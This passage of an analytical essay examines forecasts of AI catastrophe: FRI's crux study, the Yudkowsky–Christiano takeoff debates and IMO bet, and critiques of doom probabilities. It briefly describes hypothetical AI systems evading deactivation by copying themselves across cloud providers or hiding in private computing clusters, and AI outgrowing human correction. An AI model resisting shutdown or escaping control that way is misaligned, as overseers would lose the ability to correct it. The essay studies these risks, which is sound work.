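If the answer were yes, the skeptics' median would rise tenfold but by less than a percentage point, from 0.1% to 1%, and they think a yes is very unlikely. The concerned group's median wouldn't move, because its members would update in opposite directions. One would add 10 points because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Another would be slightly less worried, because catching this behavior by 2030 would mean that evaluators were doing their job well. The two camps would therefore still disagree. If the answer were no, the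 concerned group would lower its forecast a little and the skeptics would hardly change theirs.

To someone outside both camps, a yes on C would be much stronger evidence than a no. Going by the median P(C) in each group, a yes is 25 times as probable on the concerned group's view as on the skeptics' (25% against 1%), which is about 4.6 bits of evidence. A no is about 1.3 times as probable on the skeptics' view (99% against 75%), or 0.4 bits. An outsider who initially trusted the two groups equally would give the concerned view a 96% probability after a yes and 43% after a no.

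Suppose this onlooker also takes each group's forecast of catastrophe as part of its view. They would start at about 12.6% for U, the average of the two medians. A yes would move them to about 24% and a no to about 10%. They would move much further than the median member of either camp because they are also learning which group to trust. The 25 to 1 ratio is fragile, though, because it depends on a skeptic median of 1%, and at least one skeptic gave 15%. Using it also means assuming that a group that forecasts 2030 well deserves more trust about 2100, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much more.

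The wording is also ambiguous. One reader of the report pointed out that evading deactivation could mean something fairly modest, such as an AI system keeping copies of itself with several cloud providers so that the others can replace any copy that is shut down. It could also mean breaking into secure private computing clusters and running there undetected, which would take a team of human engineers. Someone thinking of the first could reasonably give a much higher probability than someone thinking of the second, even if they agreed about what AI will be able to do.

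### How far to trust the conditional answers

The same difficulty affects P(U given C). If asked to suppose that an AI system resists being shut down, a pessimist may picture a system holding out against powerful governments, while an optimist pictures a minor incident that technically meets the criteria. Their different answers would then look like a disagreement about what the event means, even though they might react identically to the same incident.

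People can also interpret the word "suppose" in two ways. Asked to suppose that a law regulating AI passes, a forecaster could hold everything else equal and estimate how much the law itself would reduce the risk, or could consider everything, including what must have happened for the law to pass. If legislators acted because AI had become alarming, someone could think the law helpful and still give a higher probability of catastrophe supposing that it passes.

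FRI's prompt allowed both readings. Based on the written explanations, Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants used the all-things-considered reading. This reading is appropriate for updating on news, and the coherence rule requires it. But a government can't use the resulting answers to determine which policies would make people safer. If some participants used the other reading, the group medians mix two different quantities.

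How long people thought about a question also mattered. One question concerned "escalating warning shots", meaning two AI-caused disasters of increasing size by 2030. The first would have to kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second, within three years of the first, would have to kill at least 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage. Participants first answered in about ten minutes and later spent about an hour on it:

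| Median answer | Concerned, ten minutes | Concerned, one hour | Skeptics, ten minutes | Skeptics, one hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(C) | 9% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| P(U given C) | 37% | 17% | 0.32% | 1.3% |

The median concerned participant started the study at 25% for U. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group judged that the disasters would raise this to 37%, but after an hour they found the disasters reassuring. The skeptics found the disasters more alarming with more thought. The concerned group's median forecast for U if the disasters happen was about 116 times the skeptics' after ten minutes and 13 times after an hour.

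Either answer is reasonable, because two disasters would show that AI was dangerous and poorly controlled but might also frighten governments into acting before something worse happened. The concerned group had only eleven people, with answers ranging from 6% to 90%, so a few changes of mind near the middle could move the median a long way. The longer version also came with clarifications about which events would count, so extra time may not be the whole explanation.

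The concerned group's median P(C) for the ARC Evals question also changed, from 40% in the ten-minute version to 25% in the one-hour version, even though the one-hour version also counted findings by other organizations, which should have made a yes more likely. Most of the study's conditional forecasts come from ten-minute answers, and these two cases suggest treating any single one of those forecasts with caution.

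FRI checked how much its rankings depended on which people it had recruited by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven at random from the original participants, allowing repeats. In the concerned group, the question about alignment researchers stayed near the top. Among skeptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of the draws, but much of the order below it was noise. This method can't correct for how FRI chose the participants. It had looked for people who disagreed strongly and were courteous, and people with middling views or less patience might have found other cruxes.

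### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The camps came closer when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. These included extinction caused by AI, a fall in the human population to less than half its 2023 level, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median implied a 40% chance that at least one would happen within 1,000 years, and the skeptics' implied 30%. They differed mostly about when:

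| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

The skeptics' figures add up to nearly 40%, more than the 30% implied by their answer about the whole period. The figures are medians of separate questions, so they don't have to match that answer.

The two groups also agreed that "powerful AI", as FRI defined it, would probably exist by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, and three skeptics answered "never". In follow-up calls and written comments, skeptics said that AI could outperform people at most cognitive tasks and still need them for a long tail of important ones. They also expected AI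 to take longer to develop physical abilities than cognitive ones. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, against 4% for the concerned group.

The agreement over 1,000 years is weaker than it looks, because the forecasts combine extinction with outcomes that humanity would survive. Before 2100, the skeptics put almost all of their 7.6% on survivable outcomes. Their median for AI intentionally causing extinction by then was about 0.02%, and the concerned group's was 12%. For later centuries, FRI asked only about all the bad outcomes together, so the skeptics may have been thinking mostly of a miserable future and the concerned group of extinction. The question about displacement was also ambiguous. One reader wondered whether it covered people who follow the advice of trustworthy AI systems, or who gradually become AIs themselves.

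FRI also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% among the concerned experts and 1% among the skeptics, so their disagreement over extinction isn't just about whether a few people would survive.

There is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods. Most research on forecasting accuracy covers geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. The thousand-year answers are better read as descriptions of what each camp imagines than as reliable estimates.

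One of the study's sharpest divisions was over long-term economic growth. In one of the one-hour questions, FRI asked whether world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The median answer was 43% among the concerned participants and 2% among the skeptics, and the lowest concerned answer, 15%, was above the highest skeptical one, 11.2%. But the concerned participants disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Six thought it would make catastrophe less likely, since it would mean people had managed to control very capable AI, and five thought it would make catastrophe more likely.

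### Different starting assumptions

The last explanation is that the camps reason differently about the future in general. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics started from the facts that the world usually changes slowly and that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group found it extraordinary to claim that people would stay safe alongside something smarter than themselves, because the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents.

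One concerned participant described the two habits as "default-success" and "default-failure". A skeptic lists the steps that would have to happen for humanity to die out and multiplies their probabilities. Five steps at 25% each give about 0.1%, which is the skeptics' initial median. A concerned participant lists the steps that would have to go right. If there are five, each with a 94% chance, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 27%, close to the concerned group's median. None of these individual probabilities looks extreme. Much of the disagreement comes from what each side assumes will follow if one of its steps doesn't happen.

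This could explain why so few near-term events seemed to matter. A benchmark result or a new regulation might change one probability in the chain without changing which outcome a person treats as the default. The same explanation fits the skeptics' greater interest in real demonstrations of dangerous behavior and the concerned group's willingness to update on a theoretical solution to alignment. The concerned group's median for U would fall to 2% if most people who had thought carefully about such a solution agreed that it should work. The skeptics' median wouldn't change, perhaps partly because the question is worded so that the concerned team would choose the panel that judges it.

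The evidence for this explanation is looser than the rest because it comes mostly from FRI's interpretation of comments and calls. FRI didn't separately measure how much weight each person gives to theory or to historical base rates. Superforecasters may rely on base rates because of their training, whatever they think about AI. Separating the effect of training from the effect of views on AI would take a study with more superforecasters who are worried about AI and more AI safety researchers who aren't.

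## Yudkowsky's debates with Ngo and Christiano

Four of the five alignment researchers named in FRI's question had already taken part in a more public attempt to get predictions on record. In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano debated Eliezer Yudkowsky on a chat server that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had set up for such disagreements. Nate Soares moderated the conversation with Ngo, and Rohin Shah added comments. The institute began publishing the transcripts that November.

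Nobody in these debates thought advanced AI was safe. Christiano's published estimate of the probability of doom, 46%, is well above the median of FRI's concerned group. Yudkowsky was nearly certain of doom, while Ngo and Christiano shared many of his worries but doubted that he could be so sure.

### What Ngo asked for

Yudkowsky's pessimism draws on expected utility theory. In this theory, an agent multiplies how much it wants each outcome by how likely a plan is to produce it, and chooses the plan with the highest total. Yudkowsky holds that an AI system able to solve many unfamiliar problems will by default plan roughly this way, even if nobody designed it to. Such a system would look for ways around any obstacle to its goals.

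Ngo wanted to know what the theory had correctly predicted. In their published conversation, he and Yudkowsky agreed that it fits much of what people already know about human behavior. But Ngo pointed out that people easily overrate how strongly familiar data support an elegant theory, and he thought falsifiable predictions were about the only reliable safeguard. He also expected a deep theory to prove useful in unexpected places, as probability theory did with the central limit theorem.

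Yudkowsky replied that such successes are rare because people can usually make the same predictions from common sense. Evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex, which impresses nobody, even though minds with some other origin could have wanted to roll down hills. Expected utility theory predicts that a person who wants money will look for a way around a new regulation that stops them from making it. He counted both as predictions of the theories, but not as advance predictions.

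Yudkowsky also argued that there is little to test the theory on, because general problem-solving has arisen in only two known cases, natural selection and human beings, and their results are already familiar. In his view, anyone who refuses to reason from these cases will end up relying on some other theory without saying so. He said he allowed for the weaker evidence by being less confident than he would be about thermodynamics. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest without a map, who should still guess which way is north and start walking.

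This is a fair defense of reasoning without advance predictions, but it doesn't answer Ngo's worry. A person who expects AI to remain a harmless tool also predicts that people will look for ways around regulations, so the likelihood ratio between that view and Yudkowsky's is about 1. Ngo doubted the inference from such everyday behavior to lethal AI. Yudkowsky offered one prediction about AI itself, that a system trained until it solves many novel problems will weigh outcomes and plans as the theory describes. He gave no date and didn't say how anyone would recognize such weighing inside a system.

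Ngo next tried to get forecasts of particular technologies. He asked Yudkowsky what the most impressive thing companies would sell before AGI killed everyone would be. Yudkowsky found this very hard to answer and suggested online anime companions that could hold humanlike conversations. Ngo had expected something more advanced. Yudkowsky said it is difficult to judge which methods will solve which tasks, even in something as orderly as the board game Go. In 2014, he hadn't foreseen that an AI system would beat a top Go player two years later.

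Yudkowsky was more definite about what he thought would not happen. He didn't expect AI to reach certain levels of ability and then stay there for ten years while companies perfected it, regulators approved it and economic growth visibly rose. He also didn't think anyone could get an AI system to make two strawberries identical down to their cells without the world ending. He said he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialized, but two months later he called this incautious and said only that it wouldn't surprise him. The original prediction would have counted against him by now, because driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities.

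Ngo also asked how likely humanity was to be saved by what Yudkowsky called a "miracle", a positive development that his model didn't predict. Yudkowsky said he didn't find numbers especially helpful there and would probably not publish one if he had it. When pressed, he said the probability was below 10%.

### Gradual or abrupt progress

Toward the end, Ngo asked Yudkowsky what he most disagreed with in *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's 2018 essay. Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in the chat, and Christiano joined him that evening. They disagreed about what the world will look like before AI becomes powerful enough to end it.

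Christiano expects AI to become more useful gradually. If some AI system can improve itself beyond human control in a day, he thinks a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, and that the earlier system would have transformed the world first. He reasons that developers will want each system to be as useful as possible, and that competitors will have spent enormous sums looking for any easy gains. His test is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with 3 or 4% at the time.

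In Yudkowsky's main scenario, economic growth stays near 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies. He argued that a small improvement in design can produce a large jump in ability, as when evolution turned an ape much like a chimpanzee into a species that could build nuclear plants. Christiano replied that AI developers are selecting for usefulness, which evolution wasn't. Yudkowsky also thought that regulation would keep early AI from affecting the economy much. For example, a system that can design a vaccine in a day would have little economic effect if approval took years.

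Each side could fit past events into its account. Yudkowsky saw an abrupt jump in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and in its successor AlphaZero. In a follow-up conversation, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky tried to measure that jump against the earlier trend in Go programs. Christiano first put AlphaZero about six years ahead of the trend, then seven to nine, then about ten. Yudkowsky worried that somebody had searched for a measure that made the progress look predictable. Christiano replied that the graph he was using dated from 2014. Neither had written down beforehand how large a jump each view allowed.

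### Questions they tried and dropped

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything that would resolve within a few years. They discussed several possibilities, with these results:

| Question | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model | Less than $10 million a year at first, then doubling every year | Neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two would surprise him much | Nobody could say how uneven the growth had to be |
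| Nvidia's large markup on AI chips | It will shrink, and Nvidia's shares will lag behind those of other companies exposed to AI | No competing forecast | Only one side had a prediction |
| World growth of 10% in one year before any catastrophe | Very likely | It would look like Christiano's view coming true | Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended |
| Income from machine translation | About $100 million a year, growing nearer twofold than tenfold annually | Use could jump, but income might not | Yudkowsky gave no probabilities |

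Yudkowsky and Christiano's apparently clear difference over Codex quickly became hard to judge. Christiano would win if income followed a smooth curve and Yudkowsky if it jumped, and they agreed that stagnation should favor neither. But new releases would make even steady technical progress look jumpy. Christiano thought the test might also be unfair to Yudkowsky, since programmers could be slow to adopt a much better tool. Yudkowsky added that competition could hold income down while the value to customers rose.

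Christiano was willing to name the chipmaker TSMC as the comparison for Nvidia. He admitted that he had made the same bet over the previous year and lost, because his semiconductor shares rose 50% while Nvidia's rose 70%. Over the next four years, Nvidia's shares rose far more than TSMC's. Yudkowsky gets no credit for this, because he made no forecast of his own. Christiano had told him that if he didn't make a competing prediction, he couldn't later say he had been proved right.

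Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most clearly on the growth question, but Yudkowsky would have had no way to collect on a bet about it. Christiano later suggested a version with a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky would win if the end of the world looked too near for four more such years, an outcome Christiano called unsatisfying.

They also couldn't agree on which trends mattered. In the comments under the published debate, the forecaster Matthew Barnett said that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the existing trend in a standard measure of how well models predict text. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that nobody had known which new abilities would appear at which score. If Gwern is right, a model can stay close to the trend on that measure and still gain an ability suddenly, so a question about "smooth progress" can't be answered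 until someone specifies which of the two to measure.

### Can a theory predict only the end?

Yudkowsky had a substantive reason for offering few near-term predictions. He said that his confident claims concern what happens after AI leaves "the metaphorical atmosphere" and the turbulence subsides. A theory can predict where a process must end without predicting its route or how long it will take.

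Yudkowsky compares AI progress to a nuclear pile, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons. The multiplication factor is the average number of these that split another atom. At a factor of 0.999, a burst of neutrons shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its size after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. If engineers raise the factor slowly from 0.9 and measure it every day, someone who knows about the threshold at 1 and someone who expects steady gains can both extend the trend and forecast the same value for the next day. Their forecasts may not differ until just before the pile runs out of control.

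AI could be like this if general intelligence has a comparable threshold. Yudkowsky said that both men knew the usual advice to forecasters and would forecast the next few years by extending existing trends. His own story was "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply". In that case, people who considered only theories with distinctive near-term forecasts would get no warning of the threshold, even if there were good reasons to expect it.

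Christiano accepted that the two views might lead to the same predictions about events before the end. But if they do, he argued, Yudkowsky can't claim that those events support him, because each would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

Yudkowsky wrote that people who accepted the economist Robin Hanson's arguments in 2008 were surprised by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson had expected an AI revolution as gradual as the Industrial Revolution. Christiano said that he had found AlphaGo unsurprising and GPT-3 much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Neither could prove his claim, because they had no earlier forecasts to point to.

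Christiano is right that Yudkowsky shouldn't claim credit for a track record of predictions. That doesn't make Yudkowsky wrong to expect doom, and Christiano didn't say it did. But if Yudkowsky gives up the claim to a track record, his near-certainty has to rest on the theory and on how he derives doom from it, which is the part Ngo wanted to test.

Yudkowsky said that Dario Amodei, who later co-ran Anthropic, deserved some credit for predicting the progress of GPT-2 and GPT-3. He also told Christiano to stop looking for exact disagreements and write down his own view of the next five years, arguing that if it proved right, people should be impressed whether or not anyone had bet against it.

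Christiano didn't think this would work, because he mostly predicted that nothing strange would happen. He wanted Yudkowsky to name possible surprises and give them, say, 20% each, while he gave them 5%. With five unrelated surprises, Christiano would outscore Yudkowsky by about 1.2 bits if none happened, and Yudkowsky would outscore Christiano by about one bit if exactly one did. Even someone who thinks the future is wild and hard to predict can take part in a test like this, because they only have to give surprises in general a higher probability than their opponent does, without knowing which one will happen.

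### The Olympiad prediction

In the comments, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed when AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for secondary-school students. A project called the IMO Grand Challenge had asked for a system that could do this. Christiano thought it was significantly more than five years away. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised at all if theorem-proving made sudden progress in 2023 and an AI met the challenge in 2024.

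Christiano first gave the 2024 date about a 1% chance, then perhaps 2%, and put the chance by the end of 2025 at less than 4%. Another commenter said that forecasters on Metaculus gave the challenge about an 8% chance by 2025. Yudkowsky said his probability was at least 16%, but he dropped the project's requirement that the developers publish the system.

Christiano then looked at old contest papers and medal thresholds. He found that four complete solutions were sometimes enough for gold, and that with four contests to try, an AI system might get an easy set of problems. He raised his probability of a gold medal to 8% and kept 4% for solving the most difficult problem on a paper, which he thought was harder.

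Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) set the final terms of the prediction. The prediction covered the contests from 2022 to 2025 and required a system built before the contest to win gold under the students' time limits. Yudkowsky's original statement was slightly easier to satisfy because it required only that the technical ability exist by the end of 2025.

No money was involved. The stake was credit with onlookers, and it follows from the two probabilities:

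- **If an AI system won gold:** 16% / 8% = 2, or one bit for Yudkowsky.
- **If none did:** 92% / 84% ≈ 1.095, or about 0.13 bits for Christiano.

An onlooker who initially trusted both men equally would give Yudkowsky's view a 67% probability if the answer was yes, and Christiano's view a 52% probability if it was no. Christiano urged Yudkowsky to state a higher number if he wanted more credit. At 33%, Yudkowsky would have gained about two bits from a yes, but he would also have lost more from a no. After an email exchange, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's prediction as exactly 16%.

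In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental AI system had solved five of that year's six problems within the contest's time limits. Both scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold. One commenter on Christiano's post at first thought OpenAI's announcement didn't yet meet the terms. A public market on the question later resolved to yes, and another commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

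Yudkowsky therefore won his bit, but he too had thought a gold medal unlikely. Soon after Christiano's post appeared, a commenter reported betting that market down from 58% to 40%. A forecaster who stuck with 40% would have scored about 1.3 bits better than Yudkowsky and 2.3 bits better than Christiano.

Christiano had also suggested a side bet that he would have won. If an AI system did win gold, he gave it only a 20% chance of solving all six problems, and he guessed that Yudkowsky might say 50%, because a sudden jump could carry it straight past human level. Had Yudkowsky agreed to that number, the AI's failure to solve the sixth problem would have earned Christiano about 0.7 bits, canceling most of his loss. DeepMind's systems had reached a silver-medal score a year earlier, so there was some warning before the gold.

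### Which problem was the hardest?

The 4% prediction depended on how the hardest problem was chosen. Christiano would have preferred to pick it after seeing the problems but thought it better to commit to a procedure. He chose problem 6 by default, to be replaced by problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, problems about counting and arrangement).

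The second exception applied in 2024. Problem 3 was a combinatorics problem about a sequence in which each new term is the number of times the previous term has appeared so far. Problem 6 was an algebra problem about functions satisfying an equation. DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved problems 1, 2, 4 and 6 but failed on both combinatorics problems, 3 and 5. Only five students fully solved problem 6, which DeepMind called the hardest in the competition.

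An AI system solved the problem that most people would have picked as the hardest, but the solution didn't count under Christiano's rule. The time limit was also an obstacle, because AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems and students get four and a half hours for each set of three. In 2025, problem 6 was about covering a large grid with tiles, which is again combinatorics, so neither exception applied. Neither company's system solved it, so the 4% event didn't happen in either year.

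| Rule for 2024 | Did an AI system solve the hardest problem? |
| --- | --- |
| Problem 6, with no time limit | Yes |
| Problem 6, within the students' time | No |
| Christiano's rule, which selects problem 3 | No |

Yudkowsky never gave a probability for this question. If he had said 12%, a yes would have put him 1.6 bits ahead of Christiano, and a no would have put Christiano about 0.13 bits ahead. Which of them got credit would have depended partly on a few words about algebra and combinatorics, written almost three years before the contest.

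Christiano made the exception because he expected geometry and some kinds of algebra to be easier for machines than for people, and the 2024 results were consistent with this. Commenters still found weaknesses in the rule. One pointed out that a machine with the right tool could have proved the hard problem on the 2005 paper in one line. Another, who had won an Olympiad silver medal and served on the jury of a harder contest, thought that winning gold should be much more likely than solving the hardest problem, not just twice as likely. He argued that an AI system could win gold by solving standard kinds of problems without being able to solve the hardest combinatorics problems, and the 2025 systems did win this way.

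### How much the result bears on catastrophe

Christiano had written that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", the abrupt progress Yudkowsky expects, from 30% to about 50%. By the coherence rule, the absence of a gold medal should have lowered these probabilities to about 24% and 28%. These are proper conditional predictions, and the result counts against his earlier views on both timing and speed. But neither he nor Yudkowsky gave a conditional probability of catastrophe.

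The missing number can't be filled in from the other two. In the follow-up conversation, Christiano said he saw the alignment problem as nearly unrelated to takeoff speed, although a fast takeoff would make advance preparation more useful. Yudkowsky traced much of the danger to AI becoming too strong too quickly for people to correct it. A faster takeoff is therefore bad news on Yudkowsky's view but might change Christiano's estimate of doom very little. Similarly, one of Yudkowsky's arguments moved Shah somewhat toward fast takeoff, but Shah wasn't sure how much it changed his probability of doom.

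An onlooker could still treat the bit as evidence about whom to trust in general. With equal trust in Christiano's 46% and Yudkowsky's 95%, they would put the probability of doom at about 70%. One bit for Yudkowsky would double his relative weight and raise the estimate to about 79%. That is a large update from a mathematics contest, and a commenter on the bet objected to updates of this size because neither man had put much effort into the question. This commenter would have multiplied Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05 instead of 2, which would raise the onlooker's estimate by less than one percentage point. Christiano largely agreed, saying that the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking and didn't directly test their models of AI.

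The smaller update is easier to defend, because Yudkowsky's 16% didn't come from his theory of goal-directed intelligence. He had a sense that theorem-proving was due for a new trick like AlphaGo's combination of neural networks and search. That fits the 2024 silver medal better than the 2025 golds, since AlphaProof borrowed methods from AlphaZero, while the gold-winning systems were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. Few people had worked on theorem-proving, so there was hardly a trend to break, and Christiano had also said in advance that the outcome wouldn't bear much on deep facts about intelligence or on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields.

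The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was also a poor measure of ability. Epoch AI argued that it revealed little about how far AI systems had advanced beyond their known abilities, because five of the problems were comparatively easy and the sixth was very hard, with none in between. Even results on a harder exam might have been little evidence about catastrophe. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that AI systems had met several "grand challenges", including chess, while being far less general than people had expected such systems to be.

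One success does not make a forecasting record. In May 2022, while the question was still open, the LessWrong post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* criticized Yudkowsky for talking as though he had foreseen AI progress better than others without a scored record to show it. He now has one scored win over Christiano, on a question that could only have given onlookers weak evidence. If Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, the expected evidence in his favor was only about 0.05 bits, because the likely answer was no, which would have counted slightly against him. At that rate, reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take about 130 unrelated questions, and the two men had agreed on only one in months of discussion.

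## Why some skeptics refuse to give a probability of catastrophe

Yudkowsky was willing to predict the eventual outcome but reluctant to forecast the next few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful but object to putting a number on the catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments shouldn't rely on any of the published estimates, because nobody can justify these numbers to a person who doubts them. They don't mind researchers or companies making such estimates, and they largely accept that a unique event can have a probability.

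If a skeptic won't give P(U), nobody can calculate by how many percentage points a candidate crux would change their estimate.

### The case against the number

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Reference classes are harder to find for political events. When forecasters considered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so. The psychologist Philip Tetlock points out that they could still have compared a Greek exit to failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

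Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is far more unusual than that. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but we can't tell from any of these comparisons whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. The camps in FRI's study also chose different starting points. The concerned group started from the large mammals that humans wiped out, and the skeptics started from how slowly the world usually changes.

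A good theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate what size of impact would raise enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it. Even the asteroid estimate covers only the physics. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that we have no reliable way to estimate whether people would manage to deflect an asteroid.

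Without data or theory, forecasters have to rely on their own judgment. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written explanations and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI.

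Narayanan and Kapoor worry that a percentage makes a guess about catastrophe look like a measurement. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her probability of doom was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimistic. They also think a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting who may release AI models openly, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't such a reason.

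### Can a track record help?

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might point to a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record doesn't help with rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecasters answer different sets of questions. The logarithmic scoring rule scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under this rule, each forecaster would have to answer around a hundred million questions before the better one had a 95% chance of being ahead.

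This number is so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores much more than the small difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. Only about a thousand would be needed if all the questions were about events that rare. If one forecaster gave each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gave each a one-in-a-million chance, and none happened, the result would favor the second forecaster by about 20 to 1. Overestimates of small risks are hard to detect, but Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling them undetectable.

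Their other objection to track records is stronger. If an accurate election forecaster announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe it, because skill at forecasting elections tells us little about aliens. Nobody has shown that forecasting skill on other kinds of questions carries over to AI catastrophe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concede that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good substitutes for the distant outcome are hard to find.

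### Does refusing a number avoid the judgment?

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman defended using probabilities of unique events to inform policy. She had co-written FRI's study and was working at the forecasting site Metaculus at the time. In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the host of the podcast Doom Debates accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. That criticism doesn't apply to their position, because they don't deny that unique events can have probabilities.

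A better reply is that governments have to act as though the risk is high or low even if nobody states a figure. Suppose a policy costs one ten-thousandth of what a catastrophe would cost and would reduce the chance of one by a tenth. By ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, it is worth adopting if P(U) is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the policy on those grounds has implicitly judged that the risk is lower than that.

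But an outsider can't infer an official's unstated P(U) from the decision. An official who thinks the policy would prevent only one catastrophe in a hundred will support it only if P(U) is above 1%, and one who thinks it would make matters worse will reject it at any P(U). Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, so their opposition doesn't show that they think catastrophe is very unlikely.

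A commenter under their essay asked how they could be so confident about this if forecasts are as unreliable as they claim. I think this is the weakest point in their case. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the commenter reasonably wanted policies that would also help if it were high. They answer in part that people who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof. That principle is defensible, but it is a rule for acting on poor evidence and doesn't show that the risk is small. AI Futures Project also rejects their proposal to classify some risks as "speculative" and give them lower priority.

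### What a skeptic can offer instead

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record of forecasting AI milestones is some evidence of future accuracy on milestones, so they could consistently give the probability of many candidate cruxes, P(C). They agreed with the Metaculus forecast on exam questions, though they thought it meant little. But only P(C) can be checked within a few years. The probability of catastrophe given the crux, P(U given C), has the same problems as P(U), because adding a condition doesn't supply a reference class or a theory.

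Accuracy on near-term questions may not show whom to trust about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, despite their very different views of long-term risk.

A skeptic can also say how much an event would multiply their estimate of U without revealing the estimate. Under the coherence rule, someone who gives C a 25% chance can say that C would triple their estimate, but not that C would raise it tenfold. If C happens and they aren't more worried, others can ask why. But a tenfold increase could mean going from 1% to 10% or from one in a billion to one in 100 million, and far fewer people would change a policy because of the second.

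A skeptic can also give a range instead of a single probability. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay Bates wrote for a contest on AI forecasts, gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. Bates preferred to show a whole distribution because he thinks averages mislead when the plausible values differ by orders of magnitude. But it is hard to make a single decision without an average. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should act as if it were about 5%. The high end of the range largely determines that average, so a skeptic who gives a range still has to say how likely the high end is.

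Ranking risks is easier than assigning them probabilities. A skeptic can say that one event would worry them more than another, or that the risk is above some threshold, without giving an exact figure. That may be enough for some decisions. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a skeptic who thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity will die. For that person, it only matters whether the risk reaches 1%. But a government can't work out how much to spend from a ranking, and a threshold doesn't help someone whose range of probabilities extends both above and below it.

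### The trouble with very small probabilities

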